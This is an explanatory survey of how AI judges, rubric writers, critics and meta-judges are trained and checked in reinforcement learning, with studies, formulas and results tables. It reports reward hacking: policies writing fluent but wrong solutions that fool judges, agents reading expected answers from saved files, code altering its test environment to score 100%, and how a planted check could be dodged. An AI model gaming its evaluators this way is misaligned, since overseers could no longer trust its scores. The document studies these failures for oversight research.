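A developer usually trains or chooses a judge before the policy starts learning. The policy's answers then keep changing while the judge stays the same. Co-adaptation means updating the judge during training to keep up with those changes. DeepSeek did this by alternating between training its proof-writing policy and retraining the verifier on new proofs. Several systems from 2026 are designed to do this for open-ended requests, where the labels come from neither experts nor an answer key.

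### How a fixed judge stops helping

A policy can improve until the judge can no longer distinguish between its answers. Suppose the policy gets the coat question right every time, and the judge gives all four answers 9 out of 10. Every Ψ is then zero under GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if one explanation is much clearer than the others.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge that scored answers from 0 to 1 against a rubric gave every answer in a group the same score. This happened in 24.5% of about 32,700 groups. In 95.5% of the tied groups, every answer scored at least 0.8, so the usual cause was a rubric that every answer already satisfied.

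The policy may also start to write answers unlike those the judge learned from. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Taught Evaluators* that human preference labels go out of date as models improve, because people made them by comparing the answers of older, weaker models. A judge can still score well on an old test while making new errors on the current policy's answers.

### Does it help if the judge is far ahead of the policy?

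A judge may resist reward hacking for longer when it is much more capable than the policy, or its resistance may depend only on its own ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these two possibilities by training policies of two sizes with judges of several sizes.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of a set of school maths problems before GRPO. The judges saw each problem and solution without the correct answer, and never changed during training. Wang measured hacking as

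h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and F₀ is that share at the start. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later, h is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The table shows two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, both with Qwen2.5 judges. In each, the judge with the larger lead over its policy is listed first.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | Steps to h = 0.3 | Steps to h = 0.5 | Average h, steps 101–150 |
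|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 times | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 times | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 times | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 times | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more often. A large lead therefore doesn't protect a judge that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the final level of hacking was lower when the judge started out better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the final level of hacking and the judge's lead was −0.30, and could be zero. The evidence on how soon hacking begins is weaker. Apart from the two planned comparisons, 12 combinations were too few to show whether it depends on the judge's ability or its lead.

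Judge size was also a poor predictor of h across model families. With the smaller policy, h levelled off at 0.37 for a 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for an 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for a 7B OLMo judge.

The policies mostly learned to write fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge accepted it. When the smaller policy was trained with the 3B judge, the judge's acceptance rate for its answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the policy's accuracy on them fell from 33% to 25%. No combination raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. Training with the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judges can't be the only reason the smaller policy didn't improve.

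Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy becomes clearly more capable than its judge. But it shows that a judge can fail within 20 or 30 steps even when the policy hasn't surpassed it, so an update has to correct the judge's existing errors as well as keep it up to date with the policy.

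### Why a judge can't simply learn from its own verdicts

An obvious way to update a judge is to have it compare the policy's latest answers and train it on its own choices. Meta-Rewarding does something similar with judgments, which the model labels itself. These labels add no information beyond what the model already had.

The reward-model loss is L = −log σ(J(better answer) − J(worse answer)), where J is the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives the tidy £35 answer a score of 2.0 and the £36 answer 1.5. If the judge supplies the label, it labels £35 as better, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. Training can lower this loss only by moving the two scores further apart, which reinforces the judge's mistake. If a label from another source marks £36 as better, the loss is −log σ(−0.5), or about 0.97, and training raises the £36 score relative to the £35 score.

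Averaging several of its own verdicts would reduce the judge's random errors, but not its biases.

### Labels from how the answers were made

A developer can avoid this circularity by generating two answers in a way that should make one better, regardless of how the judge rates them. Wang and colleagues did this in 2024 to train a judge without human preference labels.

They started with 20,582 human-written prompts. A language model, Mixtral, answered each prompt, then wrote a similar prompt and answered that too. The second answer served as the worse answer to the original prompt. With the coat question, the altered prompt might ask for the price after a single discount of 30%. The correct answer to that is £35, which is plausible but wrong for the original question.

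For the first round of training, Mixtral also judged each pair 15 times. The researchers kept one judgment that matched the known label, and discarded the pair if none did. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B Instruct on these judgments to make the first judge. In each later round, the latest judge assessed the pairs in place of Mixtral, and the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama model again on the judgments they kept. As the judge improved, it got more of the difficult pairs right, so later rounds could include them.

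The judge's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with human preference labels reached 87.0%. But agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. On HelpSteer2, a third set of human preferences, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. Training on the constructed pairs therefore improved the judge's agreement with people, but by much less than it improved accuracy on RewardBench.

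How the bad answer was made also mattered. When the researchers simply asked the model for a bad answer to the original prompt, the judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench after one round of training, about 3 points lower.

Wang and colleagues did not use their judge to train a policy, and the pairs came from Mixtral throughout. Their method solves the labelling problem but doesn't keep a judge up to date with a policy that is learning.

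### Three models that train one another

*J-Zero* applies the same idea inside the training loop. It has a challenger that writes tasks, a policy (which it calls the solver) that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers from 0 to 1. The challenger and the policy start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model. Each round has three stages:

1. The challenger trains for 5 steps. It writes tasks, the policy answers each one several times, and the challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score of those answers. If the answers average 0.7, the challenger gets 0.3. It gets less for tasks that resemble others in the batch, and a negative reward for tasks in the wrong format.
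2. The policy trains for 15 steps with GRPO, using the judge's scores. The software chooses the tasks on which the scores vary most, because those give GRPO the most to learn from.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on pairs of answers to tasks kept out of the policy's training, using the loss L given above.

Half of the judge's training pairs consist of the policy's answer and the challenger's attempt at the same task. The policy's answer is treated as better because only the policy has been trained to answer. These pairs teach the judge to recognise answers below the policy's current level.

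The other half are meant to show the judge answers above that level. The challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the policy answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the policy's direct answer to the whole task. For the coat question, the parts might include the price after the first discount (£40) and the price after taking 10% off that (£36). A policy that adds the percentages together when it sees the whole question could still get both of these parts right.

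### What updating the judge added

The researchers compared *J-Zero* with a version whose judge was frozen and with two other systems that generate their own tasks, R-Zero and G-Zero. R-Zero rewards an answer for matching the policy's most common answer, and G-Zero builds preference pairs with hints from the challenger. The table gives average scores for the smaller policy, Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
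|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, updated judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

*J-Zero* beat R-Zero by 4.2 points on checkable tasks and 8.0 on open-ended ones, averaged over 4B and 8B policies. Its 4B policy improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero did best after two rounds and then declined.

Much of that lead remains when the judge is frozen. With the 4B policy, the frozen-judge version beat R-Zero by 3.1 points on checkable tasks and 3.7 on open-ended ones. Updating the judge added another 1.7 and 4.4 points, respectively.

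The comparison with R-Zero is also uneven. *J-Zero*'s judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on preference data from outside the loop, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero had no such judge. The "zero data" in *J-Zero*'s title therefore describes only what happens after that training. The frozen-judge comparison is fairer because both versions start with the same outside information.

The versions with updated and frozen judges improved together for three rounds, then the one with the frozen judge levelled off. This fits the idea that a fixed judge eventually can't usefully distinguish between the model's answers. With a smaller 3B judge, updating still helped, but only by 0.6 points on checkable tasks and 2.8 on open-ended ones. Language models graded the open-ended tests, so some of the open-ended gain may reflect preferences they share with the judge.

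The advantage over R-Zero was much smaller when the policy was Llama 3.2 3B, at 1.1 and 0.3 points.

The judge's accuracy also rose slightly, from 92.61% to 93.95%, on RM-Bench, a test of reward models that has no connection to the loop. Nearly all of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer is plain and the worse one is elaborately presented. Accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, but fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one. Presentation, a common target of reward hacking, apparently had less effect on the judge's decisions than before.

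### When "better by construction" is wrong

The labels depend on assumptions about the models that may not hold. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the two answers in every pair, in both orders, and dropped the ties.

In the first round, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the policy over the challenger. Agreement later fell to about 66%. The researchers think it fell because the tasks became so hard that both models answered them badly.

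The labels for combined answers had the opposite problem. Claude preferred the combined answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so by its standard roughly four out of five labels were wrong. The policy couldn't yet solve the parts reliably, and combining poor partial answers can easily give a worse result than one direct attempt. Claude's agreement with the labels passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%.

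Because the judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, only a little over half of its first-round labels were right by Claude's standard. Both kinds still helped over the whole run. Leaving out the combined answers lowered the final overall score by 1.6 points, and leaving out the comparisons with the challenger lowered it by 1.0.

A judge can learn shortcuts even from correct labels. It could learn to prefer longer answers if combined answers are usually longer than direct ones, or to mark down the challenger's style if that style is recognisable. The better results on RM-Bench's hard pairs suggest that the judge didn't learn to rely heavily on presentation, but they don't rule out other shortcuts.

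Some tasks also don't divide well. If a policy wrote the opening, the memories and the offer of help in a condolence letter separately, the combined letter might read worse than one written in a single attempt.

### Updating only part of the evaluator

Other systems keep the scoring model fixed and train another model to work alongside it. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a new rubric for each prompt, and a small frozen judge applies that rubric. Chen and colleagues use the same arrangement but decide differently when to update the rubric writer. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) train a critic, a model that tells the policy how to revise an answer.

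The scores in the table come from different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| | Updated | Fixed | Source of labels | Policy's score, fixed rubric writer or critic | Policy's score, updated one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Policy and rubric writer | 1.7B judge | The policy's later answers count as better than its earlier ones | 68.0–68.3 | 69.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Policy and rubric writer | 1.7B judge | The previous rubric's scores | 70.1 | 73.0 |
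| Kim and colleagues | Policy and critic | 120B scoring model | The scoring model | 75.96 | 76.72 |

### Rubrics that separate new answers from old ones

In *EvoLM*, one Qwen3-8B model is both the policy and the rubric writer. It trains for 50 steps in one role, then 50 in the other. For a rubric r, the rubric writer's reward is

R = 0.7 · [J(r, a⁺) − J(r, a⁻)] + 0.3 · R_format

where J is the frozen judge's score for an answer under that rubric, and R_format is 1 if the rubric has the right format and 0 otherwise. The better answer, a⁺, comes from the current policy, and the worse one, a⁻, from the policy as it was 20 to 100 steps earlier. If a rubric leads the judge to give the new answer 0.9 and the old one 0.5, a correctly formatted rubric earns 0.58.

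This reward favours criteria that a weak judge can apply. One prompt asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, the model wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", which the judge could apply only by solving the problem. After training, it put 80% of the weight on whether the answer is 144, which the judge can check just by looking for that number.

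This also means the judge depends on the rubric writer to get the answer right. If the model wrongly puts the coat's price at £35, it can write a rubric that requires £35, and the judge will reject the correct answer, £36. The same model writes the answers, so its answers and rubrics are likely to contain the same mistake.

The labels are reliable only if training has improved the policy. The judge most needs correcting when the policy has started to exploit it, but the policy's later answers may then be worse than its earlier ones. In that case the labels are wrong, and the rubric writer still gets a higher reward for rubrics that favour the later answers.

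Updating the rubric writer along with the policy gave an average score of 68.6 on twelve tests with each of two kinds of label. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.0 and 68.3 with the same labels. These gains of 0.6 and 0.3 points are too small to show that updating helped, because changing how often the model switched roles moved the score by as much as 1.4 points. Continuous updating scored 69.3 when it used a comparison between new and old answers, but the frozen versions couldn't use that comparison because it requires a changing policy.

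The policy scored much lower, at 59.7, when a fixed Skywork reward model scored its answers directly. That reward model got 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for the small judge using *EvoLM*'s rubrics, so a judge's test score again failed to predict how well it would train a policy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the judge, though, because even rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B led to a policy that scored 67.5.

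### Updating the rubric only when it stops working

Chen and colleagues found that training a model on *EvoLM*'s fixed schedule didn't prevent tied scores. On 100 test prompts, 27–32% of groups had the same score for every answer during the first 800 steps, and this rose to 44% by step 1,000.

Their own system checks each group of answers during training. If the scores differ enough, it trains the policy on the group. If the scores are nearly the same, it compares the answers themselves. It skips the group if the answers are nearly identical too. If they differ, it attributes the similar scores to the rubric and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to train the rubric writer. The system switches to training the rubric writer when too many groups have uniformly high scores, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

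A new rubric's reward depends on how well it separates the two saved answers:

R = m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), limited to between −1 and 1

Here m_old is the first answer's lead over the second under the old rubric, and m_new is its lead under the new one.

The same circularity arises here, because the old rubric determines which answer should come first. Suppose it gave the tidy £35 answer 0.90 and the £36 answer 0.84. A better rubric might check that the second discount applies to £40, and so give the £35 answer 0.2 and the £36 answer 0.9. That makes m_new −0.7, so the better rubric earns −1 even though its ranking is correct. A rubric that put even more weight on tidiness could earn +1. The method can make rubrics more decisive, but it can't detect that the old ones were wrong.

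The policy still improved, averaging 73.0 on eight tests, compared with 71.3 for *EvoLM* and 70.1 for a policy trained with rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Part of the gain came from ignoring uninformative groups, since the score fell to 70.8 when the policy learned from every group. The score also fell to 71.4 with shorter target lengths for the two phases, so the lead over *EvoLM* depends on the settings.

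The share of tied scores stayed between about 22% and 29% throughout training, and the average spread of scores within a group shrank slightly. The rubric writer roughly kept pace with the policy but didn't get ahead of it.

### Critics that learn what the policy can use

A critic's advice can be correct without helping the policy improve. For example, "reconsider the calculation" is good advice about the £35 answer, but it may not be enough for a weak policy to find £36. Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better in isolation but led to little improvement in a given policy's revisions.

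They therefore reward the critic for what the policy does with its advice. The policy answers a prompt, the critic writes four critiques, and the policy revises its answer once for each. A fixed model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, the answer, the critique and the revision. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, and whether that part of the answer improved. GRPO trains the critic on these scores. DPO then trains the policy to prefer its revisions to its first answers, using only pairs in which a judge that hasn't seen the critique prefers the revision.

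The content of the critiques did matter. Before any training, an 8B policy scored 2.8 points higher on the WritingBench writing test when it revised its answers using critiques from the trained critic. It gained 1.0 points when it revised without a critique, and 0.6 when the critique was of some other answer.

Training the critic with the policy it would advise also helped. After DPO, the 8B policy gained 3.6 points with a critic trained on the policy's own revisions, 2.8 with one trained on a 4B model's revisions, and 2.3 with one trained on a 3B model's. The three critics started from the same model and differed only in whose revisions they learned from, so this is some of the better evidence that an evaluator should fit the current policy.

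Updating the critic over three rounds, as the policy changed, raised the policy's final score from 75.96 to 76.72. Three students also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. The majority preferred the version with the updated critic on 36 prompts and the other version on 5.

However, the policy with the fixed critic did all its training in one stage, while the other trained in three rounds on revisions of its own latest answers. Those fresher training pairs might have helped even without a new critic. The comparison didn't include a policy trained in three rounds with a fixed critic, which would have shown whether they did.

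The model that scores the critiques, gpt-oss-120B, never changes, so it still limits what the critic can learn. If it overrates tidy layout, the critic will get high scores for recommending tidier layouts, and each update will make the critic better at getting the policy to produce them.

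## Who checks the meta-judge

A meta-judge is also a judge, so it may make the same errors it is supposed to find. The regress objection is that adding another model to check the meta-judge only raises the same problem one level up. Scriven answers that each level costs less than the one before. That addresses the expense, but an extra level is useful only if it catches errors the previous one missed. Two language models trained on similar text may miss the same errors, and a model that checks itself can get worse, as Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge did when it became increasingly biased.

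### Using meta-judges as a filter

*Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) used meta-judges to filter finished judgments, without training any model. In its test, GPT-4o-mini judged 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which has objective labels, and 61.7% of its verdicts were correct.

Meta-judges then scored each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, and the software kept judgments with a weighted average above 4.5. Accuracy and logic each had a weight of 0.2, and the other five criteria, which included fairness and clarity, shared the remaining 0.6. A judgment that got 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would average 4.6 and pass.

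| Meta-judge | Correct verdicts among those kept |
|---|---|
| None (all judgments kept) | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a one-sentence rubric | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a detailed rubric | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude, after discussion | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude, average score | 75.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini and Claude, majority vote | 77.3% |

Some of the 15.6-point gain may come from a stricter filter rather than a second opinion, because a majority of two means that both models had to approve. The percentages also don't count the correct judgments that the filter rejected. The researchers chose these two models because they had done best as meta-judges on the same data, which probably makes the result better than it would be on new judgments.

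Discussion did worse than independent scoring, perhaps because the models' opinions converged. Having another model summarise the discussion lowered the figure to 65.4%.

A second test used a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, whose judgments were correct 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing. When Llama filtered its own judgments, 51.8% of those it kept were correct, compared with 67.8% when GPT-4o did the filtering. A meta-judge can therefore help a lot when it is stronger than the judge, but the strongest available model has no stronger meta-judge to check it.

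### Selecting a judgment or writing a new one

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a meta-judge that reads judgments from several models reduces bias. In one version, the meta-judge selected the best judgment, and in the other it wrote its own.

The researchers changed the prompt in four ways: they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one answer, said that most people preferred one answer, or asked for reasoning first. They then measured how often the verdict stayed the same. The table gives averages over the four changes and two datasets, with judgments from four models in the pool.

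| Model | As a single judge | Selecting a judgment | Writing its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.5% | 78.0% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 78.3% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.5% | 77.5% | 79.1% |

Selecting an existing judgment made all three models slightly less consistent, while writing a new one helped two of them and hurt the third. The clearest benefit was a reduction in position bias. On one dataset, writing a new judgment raised GPT-4o-mini's consistency after the order was swapped from 79.3% to 85.4%. But meta-judges that read only two judgments were generally less consistent than single judges.

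Ma and colleagues also added a judge they had modified to remove position bias. This made little difference, and the meta-judge was no more likely to select that judge's verdicts than the other judges'. The modified judge was an older model, Qwen1.5-32B, so its judgments may have been worse in other ways. Still, a meta-judge can't be relied on to pick out the unbiased member of a panel.

Debate made the biases worse. After one round in which a critic challenged DeepSeek-V3's judgments, the model's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. These figures don't measure accuracy.

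### What shared errors cost

Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If they are always wrong about the same answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the extra judges add nothing.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, all the judges give the same verdict with probability c and judge independently the rest of the time. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then c, and the majority of three is wrong with probability

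0.2c + 0.104(1 − c)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges from seven developers. The table shows the effect of that correlation in the simple model. Its first row assumes a meta-judge that is also wrong 20% of the time and approves a bad verdict whenever it would have made the same mistake.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
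|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's wrong verdict gets past the meta-judge | 20% | 51% | 100% |
| Majority of three judges is wrong | 10.4% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Majority of nine judges is wrong | 2.0% | 9.0% | 20% |
| Unanimous verdict of three judges is wrong | 1.5% | 11.7% | 20% |

When the meta-judge's errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the judge's, it catches about half of the judge's errors, compared with 80% if their errors were independent. Each added judge helps less, because the panel's error rate can't fall below 7.8%, the rate at which all the judges make the same mistake.

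Kohli's actual panel did worse than this, on a harder task. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

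A standard formula converts the correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent judges. For k judges, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Choosing judges from different developers barely helped, because their average correlation was 0.39, compared with about 0.44 for judges from the same developer. This fits Yue and Vance's result, in which a panel of five judges kept a blind spot. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

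The problem may not disappear as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models had the same developer. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the correlations among current models may differ.

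### Mistakes that a model can't fix itself

Shared errors do the most harm if models are worst at judging the answers they can't improve. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found evidence that they are. They had a model insert errors into answers to 500 hard prompts, mostly about mathematics, logic and software. One error changed a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account.

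Gemini 3 Flash then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining the error and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision with feedback fixed the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the fixed one in only 54.6% of these cases. In the rest, it chose the faulty one or declared a tie.

The same judge preferred the original answer to the faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time when the error was the only difference between them. The revisions differed in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained a larger share of stylistic changes, which may have distracted the judge.

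To test the link between fixing and judging more directly, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash compare revisions that a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. Flash chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, and 72.2% when it couldn't. A subtle error may be harder both to fix and to notice, so this doesn't show that one weakness causes the other. Still, a similar model is least reliable as a meta-judge in the cases where the judge most needs help.

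User feedback supplied some of the missing information, raising the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Flash and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen. In a smaller test, telling Flash only that the answer contained an error raised the share it fixed to 89.7%.

Feedback from real conversations also helped. The judge did even worse on these conversations, choosing the revision that addressed the user's complaint only 34% of the time. That figure is much less certain because a model decided which revisions had addressed the feedback, and its agreement with a human check (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24 on real conversations, compared with 0.81 on the inserted errors.

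### Checking a flaw that someone has named

One reply to the regress objection is that checking a criticism can be easier than producing it. If a judge writes that "the second 10% comes off £40", a meta-judge only has to check that step. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results fit this. When the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro which error to look for, it agreed well with people about whether a revision had fixed it, but without that information it often chose the wrong revision.

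Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested recursive critiquing with 32 people and 64 school mathematics questions. One group answered the questions. A second read two answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third did the same after reading two critiques, and a fourth after reading two critiques of critiques. Accuracy rose from 66.3% in the first group to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% in the next three.

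People at the later stages had more work to draw on, so some of this gain would come from any method of combining opinions. A majority vote among seven people who had only answered the questions took about the same total effort as the final stage and was right 85.9% of the time. The extra levels of critique therefore added about 8 percentage points, or five questions, over the vote.

Language models gained much less. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 35.9% over the same stages on mathematics problems that it often got wrong. When both critiques were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B reached the right answer only 1.6% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B 4.8% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and current ones may be better at rejecting two wrong critiques.

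People could, however, help check a model that was better at the task than they were. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone and Qwen2.5-72B scored 63.3%. People who read the model's answers scored 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70.3%. A further level of critique lowered the score to 65.6%, so more levels don't always help.

This reply works best for mistakes that a judge can point to, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step in a proof. It doesn't help when the judge finds nothing wrong, unless the meta-judge has other information. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench*, unlike the one that Shao and colleagues trained, can penalise a missed error because it is given an expert's notes showing where the first fatal error is.

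Without such notes, approval is weak evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on using AI agents for economic theory, points out that a verifier that fails to refute a claim hasn't certified it, and that an error shared by the proposer and the verifier would go undetected. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a related failure in a search for proofs of an open problem. There was no known answer to correct the verifier, and its faulty output contaminated the memory the system used for later attempts.

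### Where outside information can come from

The chain of judges checking judges can also end with something other than a model's opinion. *J-Zero*, for example, labels answers by how they were made. The table lists four other alternatives.

| Source | Tasks it suits | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Factual questions and mathematics with a definite answer | Accepts faulty working, and may reject a correct answer written differently |
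| Running a program | Code, and tasks that change files or a database | Misses faults the tests don't cover, and may reject valid solutions |
| Formal proof checker | Mathematics and software properties that can be stated formally | Can't tell whether the formal statement matches the original question |
| People | Writing, advice and specialist work | Miss subtle errors, and may disagree about what is good |

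Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that the source of a check matters more than how well a model carries it out. Yin treats a check by another language model as no better than self-assessment, because the two models' errors are correlated. GPT-4o's success with Llama's judgments shows that this is too strict. But Yin also makes the useful point that a check can confirm an answer without showing that it is complete. Substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution, but doesn't reveal that −3 is missing.

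Program tests need checking too. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, describe the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. When 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 of the tasks that passed review, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Another group scored 100% without solving any tasks, because the submitted code could alter the environment in which the tests ran.

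Many tasks have no tests, and if a model writes them, the tests themselves need checking. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes tests and compared its verdicts with those of official tests they had checked. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.72 on software problems, but only 0.47 on command-line tasks. Generated tests are more useful for some kinds of work than others, and a developer still needs cases with known results to find out which.

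Of these sources, only people are available for taste and open-ended advice. Their errors seem more independent than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable, so it is only approximate.

Human labels are also disputed. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included contentious items, so at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. On the rest, a model's answer may have been reasonable even when it differed from the majority's. But disagreement among people can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on the 179 items where most people agreed.

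*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judge, built to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading of the rubric, unwritten conventions among the human raters or disagreement between them. A developer who treats one human verdict as correct in such cases may train the judge to favour one group's preferences.

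### What fixed rules caught in practice

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports several months of using AI to improve prompts for reviewing contracts and code. The process changed the prompts, not the models' parameters, but it could exploit a judge's errors just as training can. One model diagnosed failures, a second proposed changes to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, approved or rejected them. Fixed rules could block a change even if the Teacher approved it.

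Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The new prompt lowered the pass rate | 6 |
| The change told the model to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The change added too many examples | 2 |
| The change replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The model passed a test that should have been impossible | 1 |

The six changes that lowered the pass rate are the best evidence against relying on a meta-judge alone. The Teacher had approved all of them, including one that cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. It had only read the changes, and the drops appeared only when the software ran the new prompts.

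The other rejections are less impressive. The model that wrote the two changes with too many examples appears to have followed its instructions, which allowed more examples than the rule did. Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught the placeholder. It had got through because the software gave a default score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply, and these default scores happened to be closer to the human ones. The study had no comparison run without the rules, and all the models came from one family.

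The rule for reversing a change was mechanical, but the pass rate sometimes depended on a model's judgment. In the two sets of tests with free-form answers, a language model decided whether each answer passed. For code quality, a model calibrated on human scores supplied the reference labels for 39 of the 54 software projects.

One of the most useful checks is Wahi's practice of planting test cases that an honest analysis would fail, so that a perfect score is a sign of cheating. It began with a mistake in a contract test, which wrongly expected the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents passed the test anyway because they had found the expected answers in saved files. They scored 100% on that set of 47 cases, compared with 68.1% when the same system had no access to files. An agent could defeat this check by deliberately failing the planted case.

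Fixed rules also enforce a wrong label as strictly as a right one. The software that imported human reviews wrongly marked a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The model being tested correctly reported the omission, and the judge counted this as an error. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which improved the score. In cases like this, the reviewer's written comment identified the violation, but the import software had looked only for a particular phrase in the metadata.
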